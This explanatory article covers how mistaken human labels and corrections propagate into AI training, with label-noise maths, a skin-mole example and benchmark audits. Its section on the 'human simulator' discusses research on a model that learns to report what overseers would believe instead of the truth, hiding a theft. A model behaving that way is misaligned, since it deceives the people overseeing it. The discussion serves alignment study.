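# How wrong human labels and corrections enter AI models and get reinforced

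## How a human judgement becomes part of a model

An artificial intelligence model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph or a question into an output such as a diagnosis or an answer. A computer adjusts these numbers gradually, using many examples. For many of these examples, a person has supplied the answer the model should learn to give. Doctors label images with diagnoses, contract workers choose the better of two chatbot replies, and users click thumbs up or thumbs down.

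People get some of these answers wrong. The training procedure has no independent way to check whether an answer is true, so a wrong answer changes the model's parameters by the same mechanism as a right one. A model that has learned the mistake can repeat it to other people. Some of them will accept it, and their acceptance can become training data. How often an error goes through all of these steps is an empirical question, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

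### Labels and training steps

A label is a human judgement attached to an example and used as the answer the model should learn. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of an email labelled "spam" or "not spam". A label can also be a score, or a choice between two responses. Training a model on labelled examples is called supervised learning.

The glossary defines "ground truth" as reality, the thing that actually happened. A label is only somebody's report of that. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference with a formula from survey research, Y = μ + ε, where μ is the true answer for an example, Y is the label a person gave and ε is the error. The training procedure receives only Y. Researchers often blur the distinction by calling their labels "the ground truth".

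Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer runs a small batch of examples through the model as it stands and compares the outputs with the labels. A formula turns the gap into a single number, the loss, which is large when the outputs lie far from the labels. The computer then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

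θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L

Here θ is the set of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes that give each parameter's effect on the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. This method is called gradient descent.

Suppose a model gives a benign mole a 20 per cent probability of being malignant. The usual loss for a two-way question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. The loss is 0.22 with the correct label, "benign", and 1.61 with the wrong one, "malignant". The wrong label pulls the model's raw score for that mole in the opposite direction from the correct one, and four times as strongly because the model was nearly right. One step still moves the parameters only slightly, and the other examples in the batch pull on them at the same time.

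### How chatbots take in human judgements

Developers train image classifiers, spam filters and diagnostic tools on labelled examples. Human judgements enter chatbots in two further ways. Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge quantity of text. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that when developers fine-tune a model on written answers, they keep the same prediction task but train on questions paired with good answers. They leave the question out of the loss so that the model learns only to produce the answer. Each word of the answer therefore acts as a label for the words before it, and a false statement in an answer is a wrong label several words long. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a set of about 10,000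 human-written examples was state of the art. Large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks, and people contribute mainly prompts and very hard problems. Lambert adds that models can recover from some noise in this data if further training follows.

Further training usually uses human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A mistaken choice therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, by changing the reward model's scores.

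What counts as a mistake is less obvious in this setting. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. A labeller makes an error by picking the worse response under the standard they had to apply, so picking the less bad of two false answers is not an error.

AI models supply much of this feedback because their judgements cost less than human ones. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of one AI judgement at under a cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that AI feedback may carry over the biases of the model that judges. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace preferences with automatic checks of the answer.

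People continue to judge a model's output after its release. A correction is a human judgement made in reaction to a model's output, such as an edit, a rejection or an objection in conversation. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each request and uses the customer's selection for fine-tuning. Lambert writes that elsewhere, depending on the application, such choices may train future models or only help the company compare models. Outsiders usually cannot tell which.

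### Five stages, and one mole

A wrong judgement can travel through five stages:

1. A person records a wrong judgement.
2. The model absorbs it in training.
3. The model repeats it on a new case.
4. A person approves the repetition.
5. The approval enters the next training set.

The error can return from stage 5 to stage 2, now with another wrong label supporting it. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data used to train it or its successor.

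In a hypothetical case, a clinic photographs a benign mole with an uneven border. The dermatologist on duty mistakenly labels it "malignant", and the photograph goes into a collection that a company uses to train a diagnostic model.

At stage 1, a check against something other than the dermatologist's eye would stop the error. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes such checks for a widely used public collection of 10,015 skin images. The researchers had laboratory findings on tissue for more than half of the lesions. For the rest, they relied on follow-up over time, a microscope that images living skin, or two experts who had independently reached the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. They also compared each laboratory diagnosis with its photograph. When the two did not match, they looked for swapped samples and, if necessary, re-examined the slide.

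Without a laboratory diagnosis, mistakes like the one in the example are common. In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) sent 804 photographs of biopsied lesions to dermatologists at nine German university hospitals. An average of 21 doctors judged each image, and the majority still called 136 of the 402 benign moles malignant. These were hard cases, because every lesion had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so the error rate in everyday practice is presumably lower. But adding more dermatologists did not remove the error. Laboratory diagnoses can also be wrong. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspected melanomas and agreed completely on 424.

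The way a collection gets its labels also determines which mistakes can enter it. *The SLICE-3D dataset* describes a collection of 400,000 skin images in which a pathology report supports every malignant label. Most of the benign lesions never had a biopsy, and the compilers assumed that they were benign. A melanoma that nobody biopsied could therefore easily enter the collection as benign, though the invented mole would be very unlikely to enter it as malignant.

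At stage 2, the best protection is a large number of similar moles with correct labels, which together influence the model more than the wrong one does. Models can tolerate a fair amount of scattered error. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* reports that, in experiments on tissue images, models compensated for mislabelled samples up to about 10 per cent of the data in a two-way task and about 20 per cent in tasks with more categories. A model may also memorise the single photograph's label without applying any rule to other moles, in which case the damage stays small. The danger is greater if the dermatologist regularly mistakes uneven borders for cancer, because moles with uneven borders then lack the correct labels that would counteract the error.

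Hekler and colleagues' data suggest that this happens. They trained one version of a neural network on the dermatologists' majority verdicts and tested it on images it had not seen. It matched the dermatologists' verdicts 75.0 per cent of the time and the biopsies only 64.2 per cent. Of the moles that biopsy showed to be benign, the network and the dermatologists each called about 41 per cent malignant. Equal rates do not prove that they misjudged the same moles, but the network's closer match with the dermatologists suggests that they did.

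Those figures already belong to stage 3. Months later, in the invented case, another patient arrives with an uneven, harmless mole, and the model returns "malignant". The error would have ended here if no similar mole had come in, or if the company had tested the model against biopsies and held it back. The choice of test is critical. If Hekler and colleagues had tested the flawed network only against dermatologists' labels, it would have scored 75.0 per cent and looked slightly better than a network trained on biopsies, which scored 73.8 per cent when tested on biopsies.

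At stage 4 a second dermatologist sees the model's suggestion and accepts it. The surest safeguard is an independent label, given without seeing the model's answer or earlier labels. Judgements made after seeing the model's answer can be much worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. The researchers had invented the AI and planted its errors, so the numbers measure how people respond to supposed machine advice in a laboratory, and the rate in a working clinic may differ.

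A biopsy offers one more chance to correct the error. Doctors normally order one when they suspect melanoma, and it would show that the mole is harmless. A wrong "benign" diagnosis isn't checked this way, because a doctor who accepts it sends the patient home and no tissue reaches the laboratory. The false alarm stays in the records only if the clinic's software files the accepted diagnosis at once and nobody amends the entry when the pathology report comes back.

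In stage 5, the company collects the clinic's new records, finds a photograph with the diagnosis "malignant" and a doctor's name beside it, and adds it to the next training set. If the record noted that the doctor had seen the model's suggestion first, the company could set it aside or send it for an independent reading. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes roughly this sort of record-keeping for a system that recognises and outlines objects in images. Each version of the data includes the origin of the annotations, the model version that exposed each error and the history of reviews. A disagreement between model and label leads only to a review, and unresolved cases stay out of training, as does a fixed set of images reserved for monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but a review prompted by disagreement would miss the mole, because by this stage the model and the label agree.

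### Poisoned data and errors without a wrong label

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts training data to make a model fail in a particular way, choosing the examples and false labels for that effect. The dermatologist in the example acted in good faith, and the pattern of such mistakes depends on what is hard to see, what the labeller knows and how tired the labeller is. Chew and colleagues complain that researchers too often treat labelling errors as either random or adversarial, when many have a structure that comes from human judgement. Defences designed to detect attackers will therefore miss an honest doctor's mistakes.

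Models also make mistakes when every label was right, sometimes by design. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* gives the example of a mole that an algorithm rates as 95 per cent likely to be benign and 5 per cent likely to be melanoma. The algorithm may still report melanoma, because its makers have set it to miss as few cancers as possible. Such a false alarm does not come from an error in the training data.

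Other errors arise from the way a model turns probabilities into a single answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes a hypothetical set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The original tags are all correct. A classifier that always gives the likeliest answer will tag every new photograph "nurse". If users post these newly tagged photographs and a developer adds as many of them to the data as there were originally, the share of photographs tagged "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. This kind of error enters at stage 3 and then follows the same path as the mole example. By stage 5, there is a wrong label where there was none before.

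### Two questions for the evidence

Most of the available experiments examine how errors pass through only one or two stages at a time. Hekler and colleagues measured the errors a network picks up from its labels, and Dratsch and colleagues measured the errors readers accept from suggestions presented as a machine's. Multiplying the two rates would not give the chance that an error about a mole passes through both stages, because the studies differ in their tasks, people and kinds of error.

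Even exact pass-on rates would not show whether a full round leaves more or less error in the training data. One model may examine thousands of moles, so a single absorbed mistake can produce many new wrong labels even if most of its repetitions are caught. Meanwhile, new correct labels dilute the wrong ones. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulated repeated retraining on hospital records and found that the number of errors let through was not enough to predict the outcome. One model raised false alarms on 20 per cent of negative cases, and people corrected a random half of those false alarms. Another had a 10 per cent rate and no correction. About as many errors entered the data at the first update in both cases, but the model with corrections held up considerably better.

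They also warn that a model can get worse while its measured performance stays level or even improves, because the labels used to evaluate it have come to contain the same errors. Measuring the error before and after a round therefore requires labels from outside the loop. For the mole, that label would come from the pathology report, which nobody entered.

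## Random, systematic and disputed errors in labels

Scattered labeling errors usually do less damage to a model than a mistake that people keep making about the same kind of example, so two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different models.

### The noise transition matrix

Researchers describe the pattern of errors with a table of probabilities called a noise transition matrix. It has one row for each correct answer and one column for each label that people might record. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example whose correct answer is i receives the label j:

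T(i, j) = P(label = j | correct answer = i)

Each row adds up to 1. Suppose office workers sort scanned documents into memos, letters, invoices and budgets, and mislabel 30 per cent of the memos. The row for memos could take either of these forms:

| Label on a true memo | Memo | Letter | Invoice | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confusable-pair noise | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

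With symmetric noise, a mislabeled example is equally likely to get any of the wrong answers, while with confusable-pair noise it always gets the one that people most easily mistake for the right answer.

Both rows apply the same error probabilities to every memo. But a memo headed "To, From, Subject" is easy to recognise, while one on company letterhead looks like a letter. With instance-dependent noise, the probabilities depend on the example, x, so each example has its own matrix T(x). If a third of memos are on letterhead, and people mislabel 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, the average error rate is still 30 per cent. The averaged row then looks the same as confusable-pair noise and doesn't show that most letterhead memos have the wrong label.

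Many of the label errors in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, follow a pattern. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, describe how seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label. They moved 3,878 documents out of the "letter" category, and 3,253 of these were memos. At most about 430 letters had the label "memo", so memos were mislabeled as letters far more often than the reverse. The compilers of the collection had never published definitions of the categories, and Larson and Leach attribute the pattern to the undefined boundaries between them.

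### Error and legitimate disagreement

A transition matrix needs a single correct answer for each example, and some examples do not have one. Chew and colleagues, whose formula Y = μ + ε separates a label from the truth, divide the error ε into three parts:

ε = β + ρ + σ

Here β is the difficulty of the example, ρ is the labeller's lasting habits or gaps in knowledge, and σ is whatever affected the labeller that day, such as tiredness. They then let the true answer itself vary between people:

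μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j)

The term μ(j) is the shared reading of example j, and δ(i, j) is labeller i's stable difference from that reading. Disagreement that comes from δ is legitimate. One way to detect it is to show labellers their own labels later and ask whether they still agree with them.

Suppose two people label remarks as offensive or harmless. One finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, the other doesn't, and both give the same answers a month later. They apply different standards, and neither has made an error. Now suppose both consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly misses it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss". That person's labels are systematically wrong by their own standard. Asking them to label the remark again reveals the error only if they notice the sarcasm the second time. If they miss it again, they will stand by the label, and the error will look like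 a difference of opinion.

Two radiologists may look at the same shadow on a lung scan and disagree, with one recording cancer and the other a scar. At least one label is wrong about the disease, and a tissue sample or later scan may reveal what the patient has, but both labels may be reasonable readings of the image. If 60 of every 100 patients with such a shadow have cancer, even perfectly correct diagnoses will be split 60 to 40 among images that look alike. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) note in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that data alone cannot generally distinguish this kind of overlap from labelling errors. The task's designer has to decide whether the label should record the disease or what the image supports. If it should record what the image supports, "cannot tell" may be the correct answer, and a form that offers only "cancer"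 and "scar" forces an error.

Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and had written down their reasons. Two months later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs when measured against the consensus, but about a third lower when measured against each person's own later verdict. People often departed from the majority on ambiguous pairs but tended to stand by their own labels. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of labels. The study also had only four labellers and one task, so it cannot show how common such disagreement is elsewhere.

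### Error rates in well-known datasets

The best-known estimate comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), who used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten standard test sets and paid online workers to check them. They found an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent, a figure that *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, still cites. The checkers also made mistakes. When Chong, Hong and Manning repeated part of the check with safeguards against careless workers, in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), the number of reviews counted as label errors, out of 1,310 flagged film reviews, fell from 725 to 541.

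Several teams have since audited benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues examined datasets that record whether a text agrees with its source in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). Jin and Zhu checked questions that people had paired with database queries in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports errors that language models found in English question sets before the sets were translated into Korean.

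| Dataset | Share with errors | Audit | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.49% | *Are We Done with MMLU?* | Errors in questions or answers |
| RVL-CDIP | 10.5% | Larson and Leach | Wrong labels, plus pages that fit no category or several |
| Four factual-consistency sets | 6.2% to 21.2% | Nahum and colleagues | Labels that language models disputed and two experts overturned |
| Seven English question sets | 0.1% to 13.4% | *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* | Wrong, incomplete or outdated answers |
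| BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% | Jin and Zhu | Wrong queries and ambiguous questions |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% | Jin and Zhu | The same, in the 121 examples with public answers |

These figures measure different things. In RVL-CDIP, only 3.84 per cent of pages belonged in a single category other than the one they were given. Another 5.17 per cent fitted none of the 16 categories, and 1.49 per cent fitted more than one. Nahum and colleagues' experts checked only labels that differed from the language models' labels, so their count leaves out any mistakes the models also made.

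Answer keys for very difficult exams are hard to check. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which academics wrote to challenge the strongest models. The auditors approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so these figures do not mean that most of the answers were wrong. But where the auditors had corrected the question or the answer, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 52 per cent, apparently because many right answers had been marked wrong under the old key.

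Some label errors are systematic. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many wrong answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, come from treating percentage growth as a fixed amount each year. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that reasoning errors from GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks whose makers copied its answers. Errors can therefore spread between datasets before any model has learned them.

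Automatic checks can also contain errors, because people write them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject working programs for lacking details that were not in the instructions.

Most of these audits cover test questions, so they provide little evidence about error rates in training data. The audit of RVL-CDIP is an exception. It found similar errors in the training and test portions, so a model that repeats them scores better.

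### The argument that errors average out

Models often work well despite error rates of several per cent. The usual explanation is that the errors average out, which requires four things to be true:

1. Among examples that look alike to the model, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.
2. The training set contains enough of these examples for the actual counts to reflect that.
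3. The model learns what similar examples have in common and does not simply memorise each label.
4. The model answers with the label it considers likeliest.

If all four conditions hold, the model gives the majority label for each kind of example, and that label is right. The model can then be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data.

How much noise a correct majority can survive depends on how the errors spread. Let K be the number of possible answers and p the probability that a label is wrong. Under symmetric noise, the correct answer has a share of 1 − p, and each of the K − 1 wrong answers has a share of p/(K − 1). The correct answer is the most common if

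1 − p > p/(K − 1)

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 gives K − 1 − pK + p > p, which simplifies to

p < (K − 1)/K

Under confusable-pair noise, all the errors go to a single wrong answer, so the condition becomes 1 − p > p, or p < 1/2, however many answers there are. Oyen and colleagues cover the cases in between. If the errors spread evenly over s wrong answers, p must be less than s/(s + 1).

With ten possible answers, symmetric noise can reach 90 per cent before the correct label loses its lead. At a noise rate of 40 per cent, the correct label has a share of 60 per cent and each wrong one about 4.4 per cent. Under confusable-pair noise at the same rate, the shares are 60 and 40 per cent. The correct label still leads, but the order can reverse in a small sample. The wrong label outnumbers the right one about 15 per cent of the time among 25 similar examples, and about 2 per cent of the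 time among 101. Under symmetric noise this almost never happens, even with 25 examples.

These limits also assume that each example clearly belongs to one class. When examples are ambiguous, errors that run in one direction do damage well below the limit of one half. In RVL-CDIP, roughly 12 per cent of true memos carried the label "letter", judging by the audit's counts. Among pages that look alike, 55 per cent might be memos and 45 per cent letters. If 12 per cent of those memos are labelled "letter" and no letters are labelled "memo", the share labelled "memo" falls to 0.55 × 0.88, or 48 per cent. The majority label is then "letter", although most of the pages are memos. Symmetric noise brings the shares closer together but leaves their order unchanged.

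### Where most labellers are wrong

A low overall error rate does not show that the correct label is the most common one within each group of similar examples, which is the condition that matters most. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 harmless moles, of which 400 have an uneven border. Doctors wrongly label 240 of these 400 "malignant" and make the same mistake on only 60 of the other 9,600. The overall error rate is 3 per cent (300 errors), even though most of the moles with an uneven border are mislabelled.

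Suppose a model learns the majority label for each group and has no other way to distinguish the moles. It corrects the 60 random errors, because most moles with regular borders are labelled "benign". But among the moles with uneven borders, 240 are labelled "malignant" and 160 "benign", so the model calls all 400 malignant, including the 160 that were labelled correctly. Its error rate is 4 per cent, which is worse than the doctors'.

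Asking more doctors would not help if most of them misjudge the same moles, as happened in Hekler and colleagues' study.

RVL-CDIP contains a small real example. The scanned text of 494 pages includes the phrase "image not available", typically in a notice that replaces a missing document. No category fits such a notice, but 375 of these pages are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels and tested them on 54 such pages. All 45 classified every page as "advertisement", including the 11 with a different label. The 494 pages make up about 0.1 per cent of the collection, so the overall error rate would not have revealed the problem.

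Oyen and colleagues show that concentrated errors do the most harm far from the true boundary between two classes, among examples that would otherwise be easy, where they can create a false boundary. In their tests on artificial data, such errors lowered accuracy markedly when only 10 or 20 per cent of labels were wrong. Many human errors concern borderline cases, where a small shift of the boundary affects few other examples. The dangerous cases are those that confuse people but form a distinct group for a model, such as the missing-page notices.

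### Artificial noise and human errors

The experiments that made the averaging argument popular used artificial noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. This agrees with the formula, because about 89 per cent of the labels were wrong, just under the limit of 90 per cent for ten digits. But the network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

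They also made some wrong digits more likely than others to appear as labels. The networks stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one, and mislabelling images as easily confused digits did no more harm than mislabelling them as random ones. In all these tests, however, the noise depended only on which digit an image showed, so a badly written 7 was no more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one.

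An experiment by Khan and Misri (2026) found less tolerance for wrong labels with a smaller dataset. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* describes a model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones, and tested it on 1,065 examples with clean labels. With no labels replaced, it was right 86.9 per cent of the time.

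| Added noise | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10% | −0.2 |
| Symmetric, 20% | −3.4 |
| Symmetric, 40% | −8.7 |
| Confusable-pair, 20% | −7.4 |

The change at 10 per cent noise is too small to distinguish from chance, though the data do not exclude a loss of up to 1.7 points. At 20 per cent, confusable-pair noise reduced accuracy more than twice as much as symmetric noise, even though the correct label still outnumbered the wrong one by 80 to 20. Limited data and ambiguous messages probably explain the loss. Averaging over noisy labels can preserve the most likely answer but still distort its probability. With 10 per cent symmetric noise, the model's average stated confidence went from 6.6 points above accuracy to 4.6 points below it, despite no clear change in accuracy.

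Each noisy result comes from a single training run. A language model wrote all the messages and labels, so the study does not measure human error. The study may also overstate the gap between the two kinds of noise, because Khan and Misri used the test examples to decide which options were confusable. They did not test sending errors to a fixed but unrelated option, so the harm may come from errors concentrating on one answer, whether or not that answer is plausible. Rolnick and colleagues' results with digits also suggest this.

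Chong and colleagues compared artificial noise with human mistakes. They used 1,827 tweets in which experts had marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Less expert workers had labelled the same words, and the researchers treated the labels that differed from the experts' as realistic errors. They replaced up to 20 per cent of the expert labels, with random errors in some versions and the workers' errors in others, and trained a language model on each version.

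Accuracy on the expert labels stayed high with artificial noise but fell steadily as the share of human errors grew. Chong and colleagues explain that human errors are related to the text, so the model can learn them as if they were part of the task. In the harder conditions, the model's score on a test set with the same kind of errors rose while its true accuracy fell. Some of the workers' labels may reflect a different but defensible view of grammar, and one small dataset is not enough to tell how large the effect is elsewhere. But the result is a reason to doubt any assurance based only on tests with random noise.

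### The human simulator

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of a rater's answer includes the rater's mistakes. On this view, a model that learns better makes the problem worse, because it predicts the mistakes more accurately, and collecting more of the same feedback does not help.

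In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. People train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases in which they believe they know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A "direct translator" would report what the AI itself has worked out about the diamond, while a "human simulator" would report what a person watching the cameras would believe. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the cameras, the translator would report the theft, but the simulator would say the diamond was still there.

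If the training answers are all correct, they cannot distinguish the translator from the simulator. But if people make 30 predictable mistakes in 1,000 answers, a perfect translator matches 970 of the labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the simulator.

Christiano and his co-authors deliberately look for worst cases, and they do not claim that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. Simulating a person may be harder to learn than reporting what the model already represents. If so, training might settle on the translator despite a few mismatches. The classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP show that models learn regular errors, but those models only had to link the look of a page to a label, without modelling what the labellers believed.

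### Students that outperform their supervisors

The main experimental reply comes from Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human supervisor. The small model labelled a set of examples, with many errors, and a much larger model trained on those labels. The researchers then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had closed:

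Performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor exactly, including its errors, would also score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

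The students regularly did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when an extra loss term reinforced its own confident answers. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. A likely reason is that a large model has already learned much of the task from its earlier training on text, so it uses the flawed labels mainly to identify the task rather than to learn how to do it.

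The results were much weaker for reward modeling, the setting closest to how chatbots learn from human preferences. Plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

Later work helps explain when students improve on their supervisors. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Moses Charikar and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of prediction problems, that the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit, the extent to which it fails to reproduce the supervisor's labels. A student that can reproduce every error therefore has no guaranteed gain. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that gains were larger when the student and supervisor had learned different things, and that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

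Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a small model's errors may be a poor substitute for human ones. A large model has no particular reason to have learned the mistakes GPT-2 makes, but it has read a great deal of human writing, including people's misconceptions, so it may recognise and imitate human errors much more easily.

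## How a model absorbs one wrong example

A single wrong label can affect a model in three ways. Suppose a model trains on a photograph of the harmless mole that a dermatologist labelled "malignant". If the trained model still classifies that mole as benign, the correct labels on similar moles have outweighed the wrong one. If it classifies that mole as malignant but classifies every other mole as it would have without the photograph, it has memorised the label. If its answers about other moles change as well, the error has spread. The outcome depends largely on how far the label differs from the model's existing prediction and on how many similar examples are labelled correctly.

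### What one training step does

Suppose the model gives the mole a probability p of being malignant, and let y be 1 for the label "malignant" and 0 for "benign". With the usual loss, the label pushes the model's raw score for the mole up or down in proportion to

y − p

This is why the wrong label pulled four times as strongly as the correct one at p = 0.2. At p = 0.01, it pulls 99 times as strongly. A label moves the parameters most when the model gave it a low probability, so a wrong label has its greatest effect on a model that gave the correct label a high probability.

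The step also changes the answers for other moles, because they depend on the same parameters. This is easiest to see in a very simple model that has one weight for each feature, such as an uneven border, and adds up the weights of the features a mole has. The step changes only the weights of the features present in the mislabelled mole. The raw score of any other mole then changes by

η × (y − p) × (number of features the two moles share)

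where η is the learning rate. The table assumes that the model starts at 20 per cent for all three moles and uses a learning rate of 0.5, far larger than is usual, to make the effect of one step visible.

| Mole | Shared features | Probability of "malignant" after the step |
|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled one, uneven and dark | 2 | 36% |
| Another uneven mole, but pale | 1 | 27% |
| A raised, pale mole with a regular border | 0 | 20% |

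A neural network has no fixed list of features, but almost the same formula holds for a small step. The overlap between two lists of slopes replaces the shared features. Each list records how the parameters affect the score for one of the two inputs. Training on one photograph changes the score for another if both scores depend on the same parameters, whether or not the photographs look alike to a person.

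Training repeats such steps until the pushes balance. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 benign moles, one of which is mislabelled "malignant". The pushes balance at p = 0.01, where the wrong label pushes up by 0.99 and each of the 99 correct labels pushes down by 0.01, so the model still answers "benign". But if the mislabelled photograph has a distinctive detail, such as the edge of a ruler in one corner, a large network can reduce its loss further by linking that detail to "malignant", and so memorise the wrong label. If there are no correctly labelled moles of the same kind, nothing counteracts the wrong label, and the model becomes more likely to call the next such mole malignant.

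### The influence of one example

The influence of an example is the change in a prediction when the example is left out of training. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define two versions of it. For a training example i:

memorisation(i) = P(model gives example i its label, trained with i) − P(the same, trained without i)

For a training example i and a test example j:

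influence(i, j) = P(model is right about j, trained with i) − P(the same, trained without i)

These are probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. If similar examples outweigh the wrong label, both numbers are close to zero. If the model only memorises the wrong label, the first number is large and the second is close to zero. If the error spreads, the influence on some test examples is negative.

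Both measures can miss a systematic error. If doctors have mislabelled 240 uneven moles, removing one of these examples barely changes the model's answer, because the other 239 still train it to make the same mistake.

Retraining a network without each example in turn would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, using a random 70 per cent of the images each time. They gave each image a memorisation score, which measures how much more likely networks were to predict the image's given label if they had trained on it. About 32 per cent of the images scored at least 0.3. When they inspected the high-scoring images, they found a mixture of unusual pictures and mislabelled ones.

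Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found this effect for 1,462 test images, about 3 per cent of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on only one training image. A single example can therefore decide the answer to another input. A wrong label on such an image would presumably remove this benefit and could lead the model to a wrong answer, but they did not test this.

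Even 2,000 training runs are too many for a large language model, so researchers estimate influence from slopes. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, use this formula:

influence ≈ −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

φ measures the behaviour of interest, ℓ is the loss on the training example, and ∇ is again the list of slopes. H describes how the slopes of the total loss change as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ corrects for that change. Without H⁻¹, the formula is the overlap from the single training step. In their tests, simply comparing the directions of the two lists worked almost as well as the full estimate.

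### Shared patterns and rare cases

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks can learn purely random labels almost perfectly, although they then do badly on new images. Arpit and colleagues found in the same year that when these networks train on partly shuffled labels, their accuracy on the true labels rises early in training, then falls as they fit the wrong ones (recounted in Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*).

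A model tends to learn a rule before its exceptions, probably because a thousand examples that share a pattern move the same parameters in the same direction a thousand times, whereas the updates that teach an exception come mostly from that one example. Stopping training early can therefore keep the rule and leave out many of the exceptions.

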